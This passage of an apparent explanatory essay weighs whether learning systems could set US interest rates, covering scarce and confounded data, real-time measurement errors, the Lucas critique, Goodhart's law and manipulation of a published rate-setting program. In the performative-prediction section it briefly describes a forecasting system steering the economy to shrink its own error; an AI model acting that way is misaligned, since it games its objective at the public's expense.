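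The Fed held too, with two of its twelve voters preferring a rise. ChatGPT gave weaker employment growth as one of its reasons, whereas the Fed's statement, as reproduced by Morningstar, described job gains as keeping pace with the workforce. ChatGPT's stated reasons may not be its real ones. One matching decision is very little evidence, especially since always predicting "no change" would also have been right. December should be a harder test because traders were betting on a rise, according to *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* (Gioino, 2026). Fitzgerald has promised another round of recommendations.

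## Too few observations and badly measured variables

The Fed's December meeting will add one decision to the record on which people judge systems that set or predict interest rates. That record grows by only eight scheduled decisions a year. Critics of delegation argue that it is too short to learn the job from, and that the figures in it are too unreliable. Their argument has four premises:

1. A learning system needs many varied examples to find a good policy, and further examples to show that the policy works.
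2. Economic history supplies few examples.
3. Those examples don't show clearly what interest rates do, because central banks were reacting to the outlook when they changed them.
4. Some of the most important inputs are wrong on the day of the decision.

Therefore a learning system is unlikely to set interest rates better than officials do, and nobody could tell if it did.

### Counting the observations

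Economists often describe an economy statistically with a vector autoregression (VAR), in which each variable depends on the recent values of all the variables. With three variables, such as inflation, the output gap and the policy rate, and four quarters of past values for each, every equation has 3 × 4 = 12 coefficients plus a constant, or 13 in total. Hinterlang and Tänzer's sample covers twenty years, or 80 quarters, and the first four serve only as past values. That leaves 76 observations to estimate each equation, or about six per coefficient. With seven variables, each equation would have 29 coefficients and fewer than three observations per coefficient.

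Neighbouring quarters also resemble one another. If the output gap is −3 this quarter, it will probably be near −3 next quarter too, so the second figure adds little. Suppose neighbouring values in a series have a correlation of ρ. Then n quarters pin down its average about as well as this many independent observations would:

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

If the correlation between one quarter and the next (ρ) is 0.9, which is realistic for the output gap, 80 quarters of data provide about as much information about the average as four independent observations. The loss is smaller for some other quantities, but a learning system would still have few recessions to learn from, since the United States had only four between 1990 and 2025.

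Financial crises are rarer still. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which the typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. A twenty-year sample from one country would probably contain none.

This seems odd when the financial system generates many petabytes of data a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). But most of those data describe the same few episodes in more detail. Suppose a central bank has spending records for N households over T quarters and wants to know how spending behaves on average. Ignoring the resemblance between quarters, the variance of its estimate is

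σc²/T + σi²/(NT)

where σc² is the variance of the ups and downs that all households share and σi² is the variance of those peculiar to each household. With millions of households the second term almost vanishes, but the first stays the same, because only more quarters can shrink it. Billions of card payments from the spring of 2020 still come from one pandemic and one response by the Fed.

Detailed data do help a central bank find out quickly what is happening now. They also allow comparisons between households under the same policy rate, such as those with floating-rate and fixed-rate mortgages. But these comparisons cancel out effects the rate has on all households, for example through wages and prices, and a rate-setter needs to know those effects too.

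It is also hard to know in advance which data matter. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of 2008, when banks turned out to hold the parts of bundled subprime mortgages whose risks their models captured worst. The authorities understood only afterwards that this was the main channel of the crisis. A program could have searched far more records than they did, but it would have had no earlier crisis of that kind from which to learn what to look for.

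### How long a fair trial would take

Suppose a government wanted to test a learned policy against the committee in the real economy, with each in charge for many quarters. It would score them by the loss function from the first section, with equal weight on inflation and the output gap. A standard formula gives the number of quarters that each would need:

n ≈ 2(2.8)²σ²/Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quarterly loss and Δ is the true difference between the two policies' average losses. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, which give a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one.

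With σ at 4 and Δ at 0.6, n is 2 × 7.84 × 16/0.36, or about 697 quarters (174 years) under each policy. These inputs are illustrative, but they are about the right size. The Fed's average loss from 1987 to 2007 was about 3.8, after doubling Hinterlang and Tänzer's figure to match the loss used here, so a difference of 0.6 is an improvement of about 16 percent.

The formula assumes that losses are independent from quarter to quarter. If losses in neighbouring quarters have a correlation of 0.5, the trial has to be three times as long.

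| True improvement on the Fed's record | Years under each policy | Years if neighbouring quarters are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 16 percent | 174 | 523 |
| 26 percent | 63 | 188 |
| 43 percent | 23 | 70 |

The last row uses the largest gain that Hinterlang and Tänzer found in simulation, and even that gain would take decades to confirm.

A trial would detect a bad policy much sooner. A policy that let inflation run three points above target would raise the loss by 9, and the same formula then gives a trial of less than a year, or a little over two years after accounting for the correlation. The country would also have to wait for the policy to take effect. A real-world trial could therefore protect a country from a terrible system, but it could not show that a good system was slightly better than the committee.

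Economists can shorten the trial by adjusting for events outside the central bank's control, such as wars and changes in oil prices. If these events explained three-quarters of the variation in losses, the trial would take 44 years instead of 174. But to make the adjustment, economists would need to know how much damage an oil shock does under each policy, which is part of what they are running the trial to learn.

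### Why rate rises can look inflationary

A learning system fitted to past data can get the effect of interest rates backwards. Suppose that raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by half a point. In a quiet year the Fed expects inflation of 2 percent, leaves the rate alone and gets 2 percent. The next year it expects 4 percent, raises the rate by two points and gets 3 percent. Inflation is one point higher in the year the rate rose by two points, so a program fitted only to rates and inflation would estimate that each point on the rate adds half a point to inflation.

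Statisticians call this confounding, because the expected inflation caused both the rate rise and the inflation that followed. If the Fed had done its job perfectly, it would have raised the rate by four points in the second year, and inflation would have been 2 percent in both years. The program would then have estimated that interest rates have no effect on inflation, and more data of the same kind would have increased its confidence in that wrong estimate.

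To get around this, economists look for rate changes that were not a response to the economy. Aruoba and Drechsel (2024), in *Identifying Monetary Policy Shocks*, write the Fed's decision as

s = f(Ω) + ε

where s is the policy rate, Ω is everything the Fed knew, f is its usual response to that knowledge, and ε is the rest. Only ε works like an experiment. If economists can estimate f, they can subtract it and see what happened to the economy after each ε.

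When Aruoba and Drechsel predicted rate changes since 1982 from the staff's main numerical forecasts alone, half the variation was unexplained. They then used a program to score how positive or negative the language in the staff's documents was around 296 economic terms, such as "labor force participation". Adding these scores and more of the forecasts left only 6 percent unexplained. Some of the improvement may be overfitting, since there were more predictors than meetings. To limit this, they used ridge regression, which pulls every coefficient towards zero, and tuned it on held-back data.

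One decision that passed this filter came in November 1994. Staff papers supported a half-point rise, but the chairman, Alan Greenspan, argued for three-quarters because "a mild surprise would be of significant value". The extra quarter point counts almost entirely as ε. By contrast, in an earlier version of their paper, Aruoba and Drechsel classed the rate rises of 2022 as almost entirely a normal response to conditions, so the fastest tightening in four decades added almost no clean experiments.

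Another method uses the prices of interest-rate futures. Before a Fed announcement, these prices already reflect what traders expect, so a sudden move just afterwards measures the surprise. *A Reassessment of Monetary Policy Surprises and High-Frequency Identification* (Bauer and Swanson, 2022) measures the move from ten minutes before the announcement to twenty minutes after. The committee makes its decision an hour or two earlier, so it can't be reacting to anything that happens in that window.

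The surprises are tiny. *Green Shields* (2025), a study of share prices and one of several recent papers to use the method, reports a standard deviation of 2.68 basis points for surprises about the current rate and 6.38 for surprises about its future path. If a one-point rise in the rate lowers inflation by half a point, a surprise of 2.68 basis points lowers it by just over a hundredth of a point. Other influences on inflation over the following year or two are far larger.

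The surprises are imperfect measures too. Bauer and Swanson looked at 322 announcements from 1988 to 2019 and found that six pieces of public information, including recent job growth and share prices, accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in the surprises. After they removed that part and added 880 speeches and other appearances by Fed chairs, the estimated effects of policy on the economy were up to four times as large. They also cite evidence that true surprises became rarer after about 1984, as the Fed set policy more systematically.

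Economists are still working on the problem. *Dynamic Local Average Treatment Effects in Time Series* (2025) addresses the weakness of the evidence from announcement-day methods. *Estimator Averaging of Local Projection and VAR Impulse Responses* (2026) re-estimates Bauer and Swanson's results by averaging two methods, one less biased and the other less noisy. The better studies agree that higher rates reduce output and, more slowly, prices, but they agree much less on the size of these effects, which a rate-setter also needs to know.

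A central bank could run its own experiment by tossing a coin at each meeting and setting the rate a quarter point higher after heads than after tails. Suppose this quarter point changes inflation a year later by an eighth of a point, and other influences on inflation have a standard deviation of one point. By the formula for the trial, the bank would need about 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails, which would take 250 years at eight meetings a year.

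### What officials know on the day

Taylor's formula tracked the Fed's decisions closely from 1987 to 1992, but Taylor used data that the Fed did not have at the time. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (1997, published in the American Economic Review in 2001), Orphanides used the Fed staff's forecasts from those years to calculate what the formula would have recommended in each quarter. The table compares those recommendations with the ones based on revised data.

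| Comparison, 1987–1992 | Standard deviation (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Formula with real-time data against formula with revised data | 58 |
| Formula with revised data against the actual rate | 52 |
| Formula with real-time data against the actual rate | 68 |
| Change in the actual rate from one quarter to the next | 54 |

With the data available at the time, the formula described the Fed's decisions less accurately than assuming the rate would stay the same. The two versions of the formula differed by up to nearly two percentage points. Revisions over the year after each decision changed the recommendation by a standard deviation of 67 basis points.

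Much of the trouble came from measuring the output gap. The staff's real-time estimates averaged −1.25 percent, but by late 1994 the average for the same years had been revised to −0.23 percent. Most of the variation in the revisions came from new figures for output itself, so a system that avoided estimating sustainable output would still face much of the problem.

An error in the estimated output gap changes the interest rate given by Taylor's formula by half as much. When inflation is 3 percent and the true gap is +1, the formula gives a rate of 6 percent, but if the staff report a gap of −2, it gives 4.5 percent. The 3-point error lowers the rate by 1.5 points, or six ordinary quarter-point steps.

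Revised data can also mislead anyone who trains a program to imitate the Fed. In 1992 the Fed's rate was below the formula's recommendation on revised data, and some observers explained this as help for an economy that faced financial "headwinds". On the data available at the time, the rate was above the recommendation, so there was no low rate to explain. A program trained on the revised figures would learn a habit the Fed never had. Developers can avoid this mistake by training on figures as first published, which Kazinnik and Sinclair gave their simulated committee, but the program will still have to make its decisions with inaccurate figures.

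Bad measurement may also explain the high US inflation of the 1970s. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) applied Taylor's formula to the data available at the time and found that it would have led to interest rates similar to those the Fed chose. *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2001) found that the Fed responded strongly to inflation forecasts both before and after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. If these findings are right, a machine that followed a sensible rule could have produced much the same inflation.

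The neutral rate is even harder to measure than the output gap, because later revisions never settle its value. The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC’s Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) lists six inflation-adjusted estimates for the end of 2025, ranging from just under 1 percent to just over 3 percent. In Taylor's formula, an error in the neutral rate changes the policy rate by the same amount. With inflation at 3 percent and no output gap, the formula gives a policy rate of 4.5 percent if the neutral rate is 1 percent and 6.5 percent if it is 3 percent.

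Estimates from a single model are also uncertain. The Cleveland Fed (2025) estimated a neutral rate of 3.7 percent before subtracting inflation, with a 68 percent band from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports a 95 percent band from 1.55 to 5.95 percent for the long-run trend in interest rates as investors saw it in 2022.

In August 2026, estimates of the neutral interest rate differed enough to leave unclear whether the Fed was stimulating the economy or restraining it. *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (Cúrdia, 2026) estimated a neutral rate of about 1.5 percent after inflation. The policy rate was 3.5 to 3.75 percent and inflation was about 3 percent, so the policy rate after inflation was about 0.5 to 0.75 percent, which was below that estimate and therefore stimulating. But Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy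 stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026) reported that policymakers' own long-run estimates put the same policy rate perhaps half a point above neutral, which would be restraining.

Most of that disagreement comes from the choice of inflation figure. The policymakers' median estimate in March was 3.1 percent before subtracting inflation, or 1.1 percent after subtracting the 2 percent target. After subtracting actual inflation of 3 percent, the policy rate was also below 1.1 percent. The designers of a learning system would have to make the same choice, and it could easily go unnoticed in the code.

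Designers can also teach a system to allow for bad data. Orphanides, Porter and colleagues (1999) added realistic errors in the output gap to the Fed's model of the economy. The errors made outcomes substantially worse, but a rule that reacted less to the gap recovered part of the loss. In Cúrdia's simulations, when the Fed knew the neutral rate exactly, it did best by following a short-run estimate, which kept unemployment about 0.2 points closer to its goal than a smoother medium-run estimate did. With realistic errors, the medium-run estimate did slightly better and the interest rate moved less. A program trained with perfect information would therefore learn to rely too heavily on the short-run estimate.

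### Ways around the shortage

One reply to the shortage of observations is to use data from several countries. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (Teryoshin, 2023) used real-time data from nine countries and found that economies were more stable when interest rates stayed closer to a rule, mainly because inflation was steadier. Nine countries over twenty years provide 720 quarterly observations, which sounds like enough to ease the shortage.

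Pooling data from several countries adds less information when oil shocks and pandemics affect all of them at once. If every pair of N countries has a correlation of r, the data are equivalent to those from about N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent countries. With nine countries and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Pooling also assumes that an interest rate rise works in the same way everywhere, although mortgages in some countries have floating rates and most American ones are fixed for decades. Confounding remains too, since central banks may depart from a rule because their economies are already in trouble. Pooling helps most with rare events, because another country may have had a burst of inflation or a banking crisis that is missing from the home country's data.

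Simulation can supply all the trials that reinforcement learning needs, but simulated data contain no information about the real economy beyond what went into the simulator. Suppose 80 quarters of real data are too few to establish whether a one-point rate rise lowers inflation by 0.2 or 0.8 points. Ten million simulated quarters that assume an effect of 0.5 points won't resolve that uncertainty. Developers can still train a system on many simulators that cover the plausible range, so that it doesn't depend entirely on one of them.

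Economic theory is a more promising source of extra information. A designer can build in the assumption that higher rates do not cause inflation, which rules out the strange behaviour of Hinterlang and Tänzer's neural-network economy. *Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale Bayesian VARs* (2025) partly takes this approach, combining market surprises with restrictions on how certain variables can initially respond. In its small model, it also holds the responses of seven core variables constant over time to get firmer estimates.

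Bayesian methods can improve an estimate by combining data with theory, but they also make it depend on the theory. Suppose theory suggests that a one-point rise changes inflation by −0.5, give or take 0.25, while the data suggest +0.1, give or take 0.5. Weighting each figure by the inverse square of its uncertainty gives −0.38. This is much more sensible than +0.1, but four-fifths of the weight comes from the theory, so twenty years of data will do little to correct the estimate if the theory is wrong.

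McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, give reason to worry about how much theory can do. They simulated data from a standard model in which households and firms plan ahead, then tried to recover the model's parameters from those data, starting each search at the correct values. The forecasts stopped improving after about 100 years of simulated data. After 275 years, many parameters were still wrong, and the estimate of how strongly working hours respond to wages was about 93 percent too low. They reckon that reliable estimates would take thousands of years of data from an economy that never changed.

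They also fed the model real US data with the labels shuffled, so that it might receive hours worked in place of investment. Of the 5,039 ways to shuffle the seven series, about 38 percent gave better forecasts than the correct labels on one measure, and 51 percent did on another. This suggests that the theory in the model added little to its forecasts.

The study covers only one model, and McDonald and Shalizi could not explain why their estimates from real data differed from those of the model's creators. Once they took the model's prior assumptions into account, no shuffled version fitted the training years better than the correct one. A model with some badly estimated parameters might still recommend a good interest rate if the best rate hardly depends on those parameters. But anyone who relies on theory to make up for scarce data should run the same two checks first.

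A newer reply to the counting argument is that large language models do not have only the 80 quarters to learn from. They have already been pretrained on a vast amount of writing about inflation, wars, bank failures and central banks in many countries. A large number of parameters is not a problem in itself either. BIS notes that very large models have often predicted better than smaller traditional ones, contrary to what statisticians used to expect.

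Some evidence suggests that text helps. Aruoba and Drechsel found that the tone of the Fed staff's writing predicted errors in the staff's own numerical forecasts, and that just one of their 296 tone scores was enough to predict errors in the unemployment forecast. A system that read the documents could have used this information. A system that reasoned better might also find natural experiments that economists have missed.

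Still, most of the text about interest rates that language models are trained on consists of conclusions that economists drew from the same short and confounded record. A thousand papers on the recession of 1981–82 contain a great deal of detail, but all of it is about one recession. Pretraining can bring a system up to the level of a very well-read economist, which much weakens the claim that it cannot learn the job, but it would still take 174 years to show that the system does the job slightly better.

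### Officials face the same shortage

Members of the committee also learn from eight meetings a year. A governor who serves a full fourteen-year term attends about 112, and may see one financial crisis or none. Officials use the same output gap, neutral rate and confounded history as a learning system would. Edward Robinson, the chief economist of Singapore's central bank, admitted that central banks had shown a "collective failure to foresee the persistence of inflation" after the pandemic, according to Finextra's *AI not ready for central bank policy making*. He still wanted AI only to support the bank's main models, because it lacked their clear account of how the economy works.

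The argument at the start of this section therefore has a gap. It shows that data are scarce, but scarce data justify keeping the committee only if people make better use of them than machines do, since both have the same short record to learn from. If it would take 174 years to show that a learned policy was slightly better than the committee, it would take as long to show that it was slightly worse.

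Danielsson trusts people with rare events because they can draw on a lifetime of experience and on knowledge of history, politics and ethics. This was a strong argument in 2023 against systems trained only on economic data. It is weaker against language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about all three subjects, though such text is not equivalent to the experience of managing a bank run.

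A more lasting difference between officials and policy networks is how they act when they have little relevant data. An official facing something new can say so, ask for more information and move cautiously. A policy network returns an interest rate for any input, however far it is from the training data, with no indication that the rate is a guess. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that such systems give confident advice on questions about which they have almost no data.

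A central bank can partly correct for this by training many versions on different samples and simulators and comparing their recommendations. Hinterlang and Tänzer's two learned formulas, for example, could differ by more than four points on the same inflation and output gap. A committee that saw both recommendations would know that the data were not enough to settle the question, which it might not realize from seeing only one.

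## An economy that changes and reacts to policy

Even 174 years of data would be of limited use if the economy changed during that time. A learning system relies on relations between economic variables in past data, and those relations can change (structural change) in three ways. The economy can gradually change for reasons unrelated to the central bank, such as an ageing population or the spread of a new technology. People can respond to a change in policy, perhaps by asking for bigger pay rises once the bank tolerates more inflation. People who know how the decision-maker works can also try to exploit it. For example, a hedge fund might push up a market price that it knows the program uses.

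Retraining on recent data can deal with slow drift reasonably well. It works less well when the system's own decisions cause the change.

### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, economists forecast the US economy with large statistical models and used the same models to compare policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, accepted that the short-term forecasts were good but argued that this was no evidence that the policy comparisons were right. The models had the form

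yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is a random shock and θ stands for the numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, an economist changed x and left θ alone. But θ summarises how households and firms behave, and their behaviour depends on what they expect policy to be. A lasting change in x therefore changes θ too.

Take an economy in which

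inflation = expected inflation − 0.5(u − 5)

and u is the unemployment rate in percent. Suppose that for twenty years people have expected inflation of 2 percent. A learning system trained on those years would fit them very well, and it would also do well on any years held back for testing. It would predict that holding unemployment at 4 percent means steady inflation of 2.5 percent, which looks like a good bargain. But once the central bank adopts this policy, people notice that inflation is no longer 2 percent and start to expect whatever it was the year before.

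| Year | Expected inflation | System's prediction | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The prediction is exactly right in the first year, so a one-year trial would have supported the policy. Getting inflation back to 2 percent would then take, for example, two years of 7 percent unemployment, which would cancel the whole gain in employment. If people understood the policy from the start, it would not lower unemployment even in the first year, because they would expect the inflation it produced, and in the equation unemployment is 5 percent whenever expectations are correct.

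Lucas thought consumer spending was the easiest example to discuss with confidence. Suppose people spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of lasting income and nothing from temporary windfalls. If lasting changes account for 80 percent of the variation in income, a statistical model will estimate that people spend 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 cents of an average extra dollar. Suppose the government then starts raising and cutting taxes from year to year to steady the economy, and lasting changes fall to half of the variation. People then spend 45 cents of an average extra dollar, so the old model overestimates the effect of income on spending by 60 percent, even though people's attitude to saving hasn't changed.

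Economists still disagree about how much this matters in practice. Keynesians questioned whether it explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. For a learned policy, it depends partly on how far the policy departs from past practice. A larger departure could improve more on the committee's decisions, but past data would be a poorer guide to how people would respond.

### Goodhart's law

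In the 1970s, several central banks began to base policy on the growth of the money supply, because it had been closely related to spending and prices. These relationships soon broke down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. By his own account, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), he meant it as a joke. He had expected some trouble after the oil shock of 1973, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

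Selection could explain part of that pattern. A central bank picks the measure that has fitted best, and some of that fit will have been luck. A learning system that searches through thousands of relations for the strongest one is even more exposed to this problem. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people have since applied the law far beyond its original wording, to almost any measure that someone pursues too hard.

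### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers came to the same problem much later. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and so charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let D(θ) be the data that the world produces when a model with parameters θ is in use. A model θ* is stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

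θ* = the θ that minimises E[loss of θ on D(θ*)]

Retraining a stable model on new data gives back the same model. An optimal model has to pass a harder comparison, in which the data change with each candidate:

the θ that minimises E[loss of θ on D(θ)]

A simplified version of Perdomo and colleagues' example shows how the two can differ. In it, a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ when the model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ, so a higher prediction makes heads more likely. A model that starts by predicting 0.7 raises the true probability to 0.74. Retraining moves the prediction to 0.74, which raises the true probability to 0.748, and further retraining settles at 0.75, where the prediction is correct and the average squared error is 0.1875. A model that predicted 0.833 would be wrong, because the true probability would rise only to 0.767, but its average squared error would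 be lower, at 0.1833, because the coin would be more predictable.

"Optimal" here means only having the smallest prediction error. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), distinguishes learning, which fits a model to the world as it is, from steering, which changes the world to make it easier to predict. A forecasting system with some control over interest rates could lower its error by steering, as Danielsson and Uthemann also warn, and the public might not like the resulting economy.

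For a program that chooses interest rates, the loss would measure inflation and output instead of prediction error, but the program can get stuck in the same way. In the earlier example of officials who want too much output, inflation of 3 percent is a stable point, although 2 percent would be better for everyone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never give a reason to change the model. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the loss at the stable point can exceed the lowest achievable loss by any amount. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's predictions can pass very demanding checks against outcomes while its performative risk, the expected loss on the data it produces, is as high as possible. A central bank therefore couldn't conclude from accurate forecasts that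 its policy was good.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model, retraining converges to a stable point close to the optimal one. This suggests changing policy in small steps. But their basic framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whereas in the Lucas example the same policy produced higher inflation every year.

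### Learning from past changes in policy

In 1980, the economist Christopher Sims partly answered Lucas by arguing that a statistical model can learn how people reacted to changes in policy if its data include such changes. Danielsson and Uthemann apply this argument to AI. They conclude that a modern system should do much better than the statistical models Lucas criticised, because governments have tried so many policies. The system would still have no basis for predicting the effects of a policy unlike any in its training data.

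Something close to the experiment in the table happened in the United States in the late 1960s. Unemployment was below 4 percent from 1966 to 1969, and inflation rose from under 2 percent in 1965 to over 5 percent by the end of the decade. A system trained on those years could learn that low unemployment may cause inflation to keep rising. Hinterlang and Tänzer's data start in 1987, so they exclude this period. But adding older data means learning from an economy with stronger unions and far more factory jobs. Lucas noticed that forecasters in his day rarely used figures from before 1947, even though the Depression and the war contained the most extreme policy changes on record.

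Handing the decision to a program would itself be a change of policy that no country has tried. Firms and unions might trust the program more than a committee, or less, and past data can't show which.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents (2023)* suggests a way around this limit. It argues that simulated people built from language models are less exposed to the Lucas critique because they can reason about a new situation instead of following a fixed rule. A central bank could tell thousands of them that software now sets interest rates and ask what pay rise they would demand. The answers would be useful, but they would come from models trained on far more economics, including Lucas's work, than most real wage negotiators have read.

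### Retraining, caution and economic theory

Suppose the system in the Lucas example retrains every year, adjusting its equation to match the latest inflation figure. In the second year it predicts 2.5 percent, and inflation turns out to be 3 percent. The next year it predicts 3 percent, and inflation is 3.5 percent. The error is never more than half a point, which is small for an inflation forecast, but inflation keeps rising. If the system also learns that inflation has been rising by half a point a year, its forecasts become perfect. It may still attribute the rise to an outside trend rather than its own policy, because unemployment has been at 4 percent throughout and the new data don't show how inflation behaves at any other rate. This illustrates Lucas's distinction between forecasting and policy advice.

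Robust control, a more cautious method from engineering, considers several models of the economy and picks the policy whose worst result across them is the least bad. Suppose a central bank doesn't know whether expected inflation will stay at 2 percent or follow last year's inflation. It scores each year by adding the squared gap between inflation and 2 percent to the squared excess of unemployment over 4 percent. The table shows the total scores over four years.

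| Unemployment held at | Loss if expectations stay at 2 | Loss if they follow last year's inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 1.00 | 7.50 |
| 4.5 percent | 1.25 | 2.88 |
| 5 percent | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Of these three policies, 4.5 percent is the choice under robust control, because it has the smallest worst-case loss, 2.88. Over eight years the choice would be 5 percent, since rising inflation would have longer to do damage. The method leads to sensible choices even when policymakers don't know how people will react, as long as someone has thought of the reaction and put it in the table. *Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy*, a New York Fed staff report (Lenzu 2026), argues that the spread of AI makes robust strategies more valuable than relying solely on estimated relations between inflation and the output gap.

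A third approach is to build the simulator from economic theory and have a program learn only part of it. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated households to copy real ones in survey data. They then placed these households in a structural model, which derives the economy's movements from households' decisions, budgets and markets. The model's one-year forecasts for output, consumption and productive capital in 2024 were within 0.8 percent of the actual levels. It was less accurate around sudden turning points such as the pandemic, but when the researchers fed in the 2020 fall in working hours, it reproduced the drop in output and consumption and the rebound in 2021.

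The theory in this model does not fully answer Lucas's critique, because the households copy what people did under past policies. Mi and colleagues tested how the model responds to a new policy, heavier government borrowing, and some of the short-run effects matched those in a standard economic model. This check is useful, though the standard model could be wrong about the same things.

Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, designed an experiment that trains a small language model in six structural simulators. They expect training in several simulators to help the model cope with an unfamiliar one, but not to remove errors in the simulators themselves. Each policy action enters the simulated economy as a shock that fades over time, so simulated households seem to have no way of learning that a new decision-maker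 is in charge. Theehavioral changes that would follow from learning this, which structural models were meant to capture, would then be missing. A better test would re-solve each simulator with households expecting the learned policy.

### Traders who can copy the program

If a program that sets the interest rate is published, anyone can run it on millions of invented inputs to find out exactly what makes it change the rate, which they can't do with a committee. Much of this predictability is welcome, because markets that expect a rate rise start raising other interest rates before it happens. It becomes a problem if traders can also influence the inputs.

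Suppose a program responds to a market measure of expected inflation as strongly as Taylor's formula responds to inflation. A fund that pushes the measure up by a tenth of a point just before the meeting raises the policy rate by 15 basis points. If two-year bond yields rise by the same amount, a $10 billion bet against two-year government bonds gains nearly $30 million, before subtracting the cost of moving the market. If the program rounds to the nearest quarter point, a much smaller push could raise the rate by a full quarter point when the unrounded rate is just below a rounding threshold, and the fund could identify such a day by running its own copy of the program.

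A central bank can guard against manipulation by averaging prices over several weeks or by using only official statistics, which no single trader can move much. Both make the program slower to respond to real news. Keeping the program secret would make it harder to copy, but the public could no longer check that the bank had followed it. Interest-rate decisions are still harder to game than bank supervision, where the banks themselves report most of the data a program would use.

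Investors can also exploit a predictable decision-maker without manipulating its inputs. If they know that the program cuts rates whenever share prices fall by 20 percent, they have less reason to fear a crash and more reason to borrow and buy shares. Investors have long suspected the Fed of behaving like this, but they can't be certain what a committee will do.

Danielsson and Uthemann worry about everyone using the same models. Advanced systems are so expensive to build that banks and the authorities may end up buying from the same few suppliers. Banks would then tend to buy and sell at the same time, making booms and busts bigger, and an authority could miss a danger because its system had the same blind spot as the banks' systems. In 1987, trading programs that sold automatically as prices fell helped turn a decline into the largest one-day crash in US stock market history.

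Shared models would also make market prices and private forecasts less useful as a check on the central bank. Suppose the bank averages 20 inflation forecasts, each with a typical error of one point. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of about 0.22 points. If the forecasters use similar models and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 0.9 points, hardly better than a single forecast. A central bank program that used a similar model could then count the 20 forecasts as independent support for its own. Danielsson and Uthemann advise authorities to use different systems from the firms they oversee.

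### The AI boom

A learning system would today have to interpret changes such as the AI investment boom. In a July 2026 BIS bulletin, *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues warned that AI "blurs cyclical signals" because it affects demand and supply at once. Building data centres adds to demand immediately and can push up prices. Higher productivity would let the economy produce more and hold prices down, but nobody knows how large that effect will be or when it will come.

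US spending on data centres and related technology facilities has reached 0.8 percent of GDP, according to 中财网's *暗示美联储？国际清算银行：AI时代通胀趋势难辨 小心政策失当！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the bulletin. The report adds that a central bank could mistake strong investment for overheating when the economy's capacity is also growing, or miss excess demand because productivity gains are hiding it.

The two readings can lead to different interest rates. Taylor's formula gave 6.7 percent for 2026 earlier, based on the optimistic reading that the economy can sustain its current output. If output is instead 2 percent above the sustainable level, the formula gives 7.7 percent. But faster productivity growth normally also raises the neutral rate, because firms want to borrow more to invest. If the neutral rate has risen by one point, the formula gives 7.7 percent under the optimistic reading too. A system would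 need to estimate both effects correctly, but its training data contain very few technology booms.

AI may also change how the economy responds to a given amount of demand. Lenzu argues that it can alter how firms pass costs into prices even when measured spare capacity stays the same. Fair Observer's *When AI Confuses the Central Banker* (2026) suggests that inflation could become either more or less sensitive to demand. Pricing software lets firms react to demand almost at once, which would make inflation more sensitive, but if the software mainly tracks competitors' prices, inflation could become less sensitive. In the Lucas example, the 0.5 in the equation would change, and a system trained before the boom would still use the old number.

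Officials also disagree about how AI affects inflation. Before he became Fed chairman, Kevin Warsh argued that AI could do much to lower inflation, as Schmedders (2026) notes in *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*. In July, the Chinese financial site 金融界's *“央行的央行”警告：AI正成为利率决策的干扰项* (2026) reported that Warsh's camp saw room for rate cuts, while more officials feared that the building boom would keep inflation above 2 percent for a long time. Warsh nevertheless voted with the rest of the committee to raise rates in September. By then the economy was even harder to interpret, because a conflict in the Middle East had disrupted energy supplies from late February, as BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes.

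### Whether people notice a break sooner

Defenders of the committee often assume that experienced people would spot a change like this before a machine would. The late 1990s are the best case for that view. According to Fair Observer, the Fed eventually concluded that information technology had raised productivity growth and that the economy could grow faster without causing inflation. Suppose a program had learned from earlier data that inflation starts to rise when unemployment falls below 6 percent. With unemployment at 4.5 percent and the same 0.5 in its equation, it would have wrongly predicted that inflation would rise by three-quarters of a point a year, and it would probably have raised rates.

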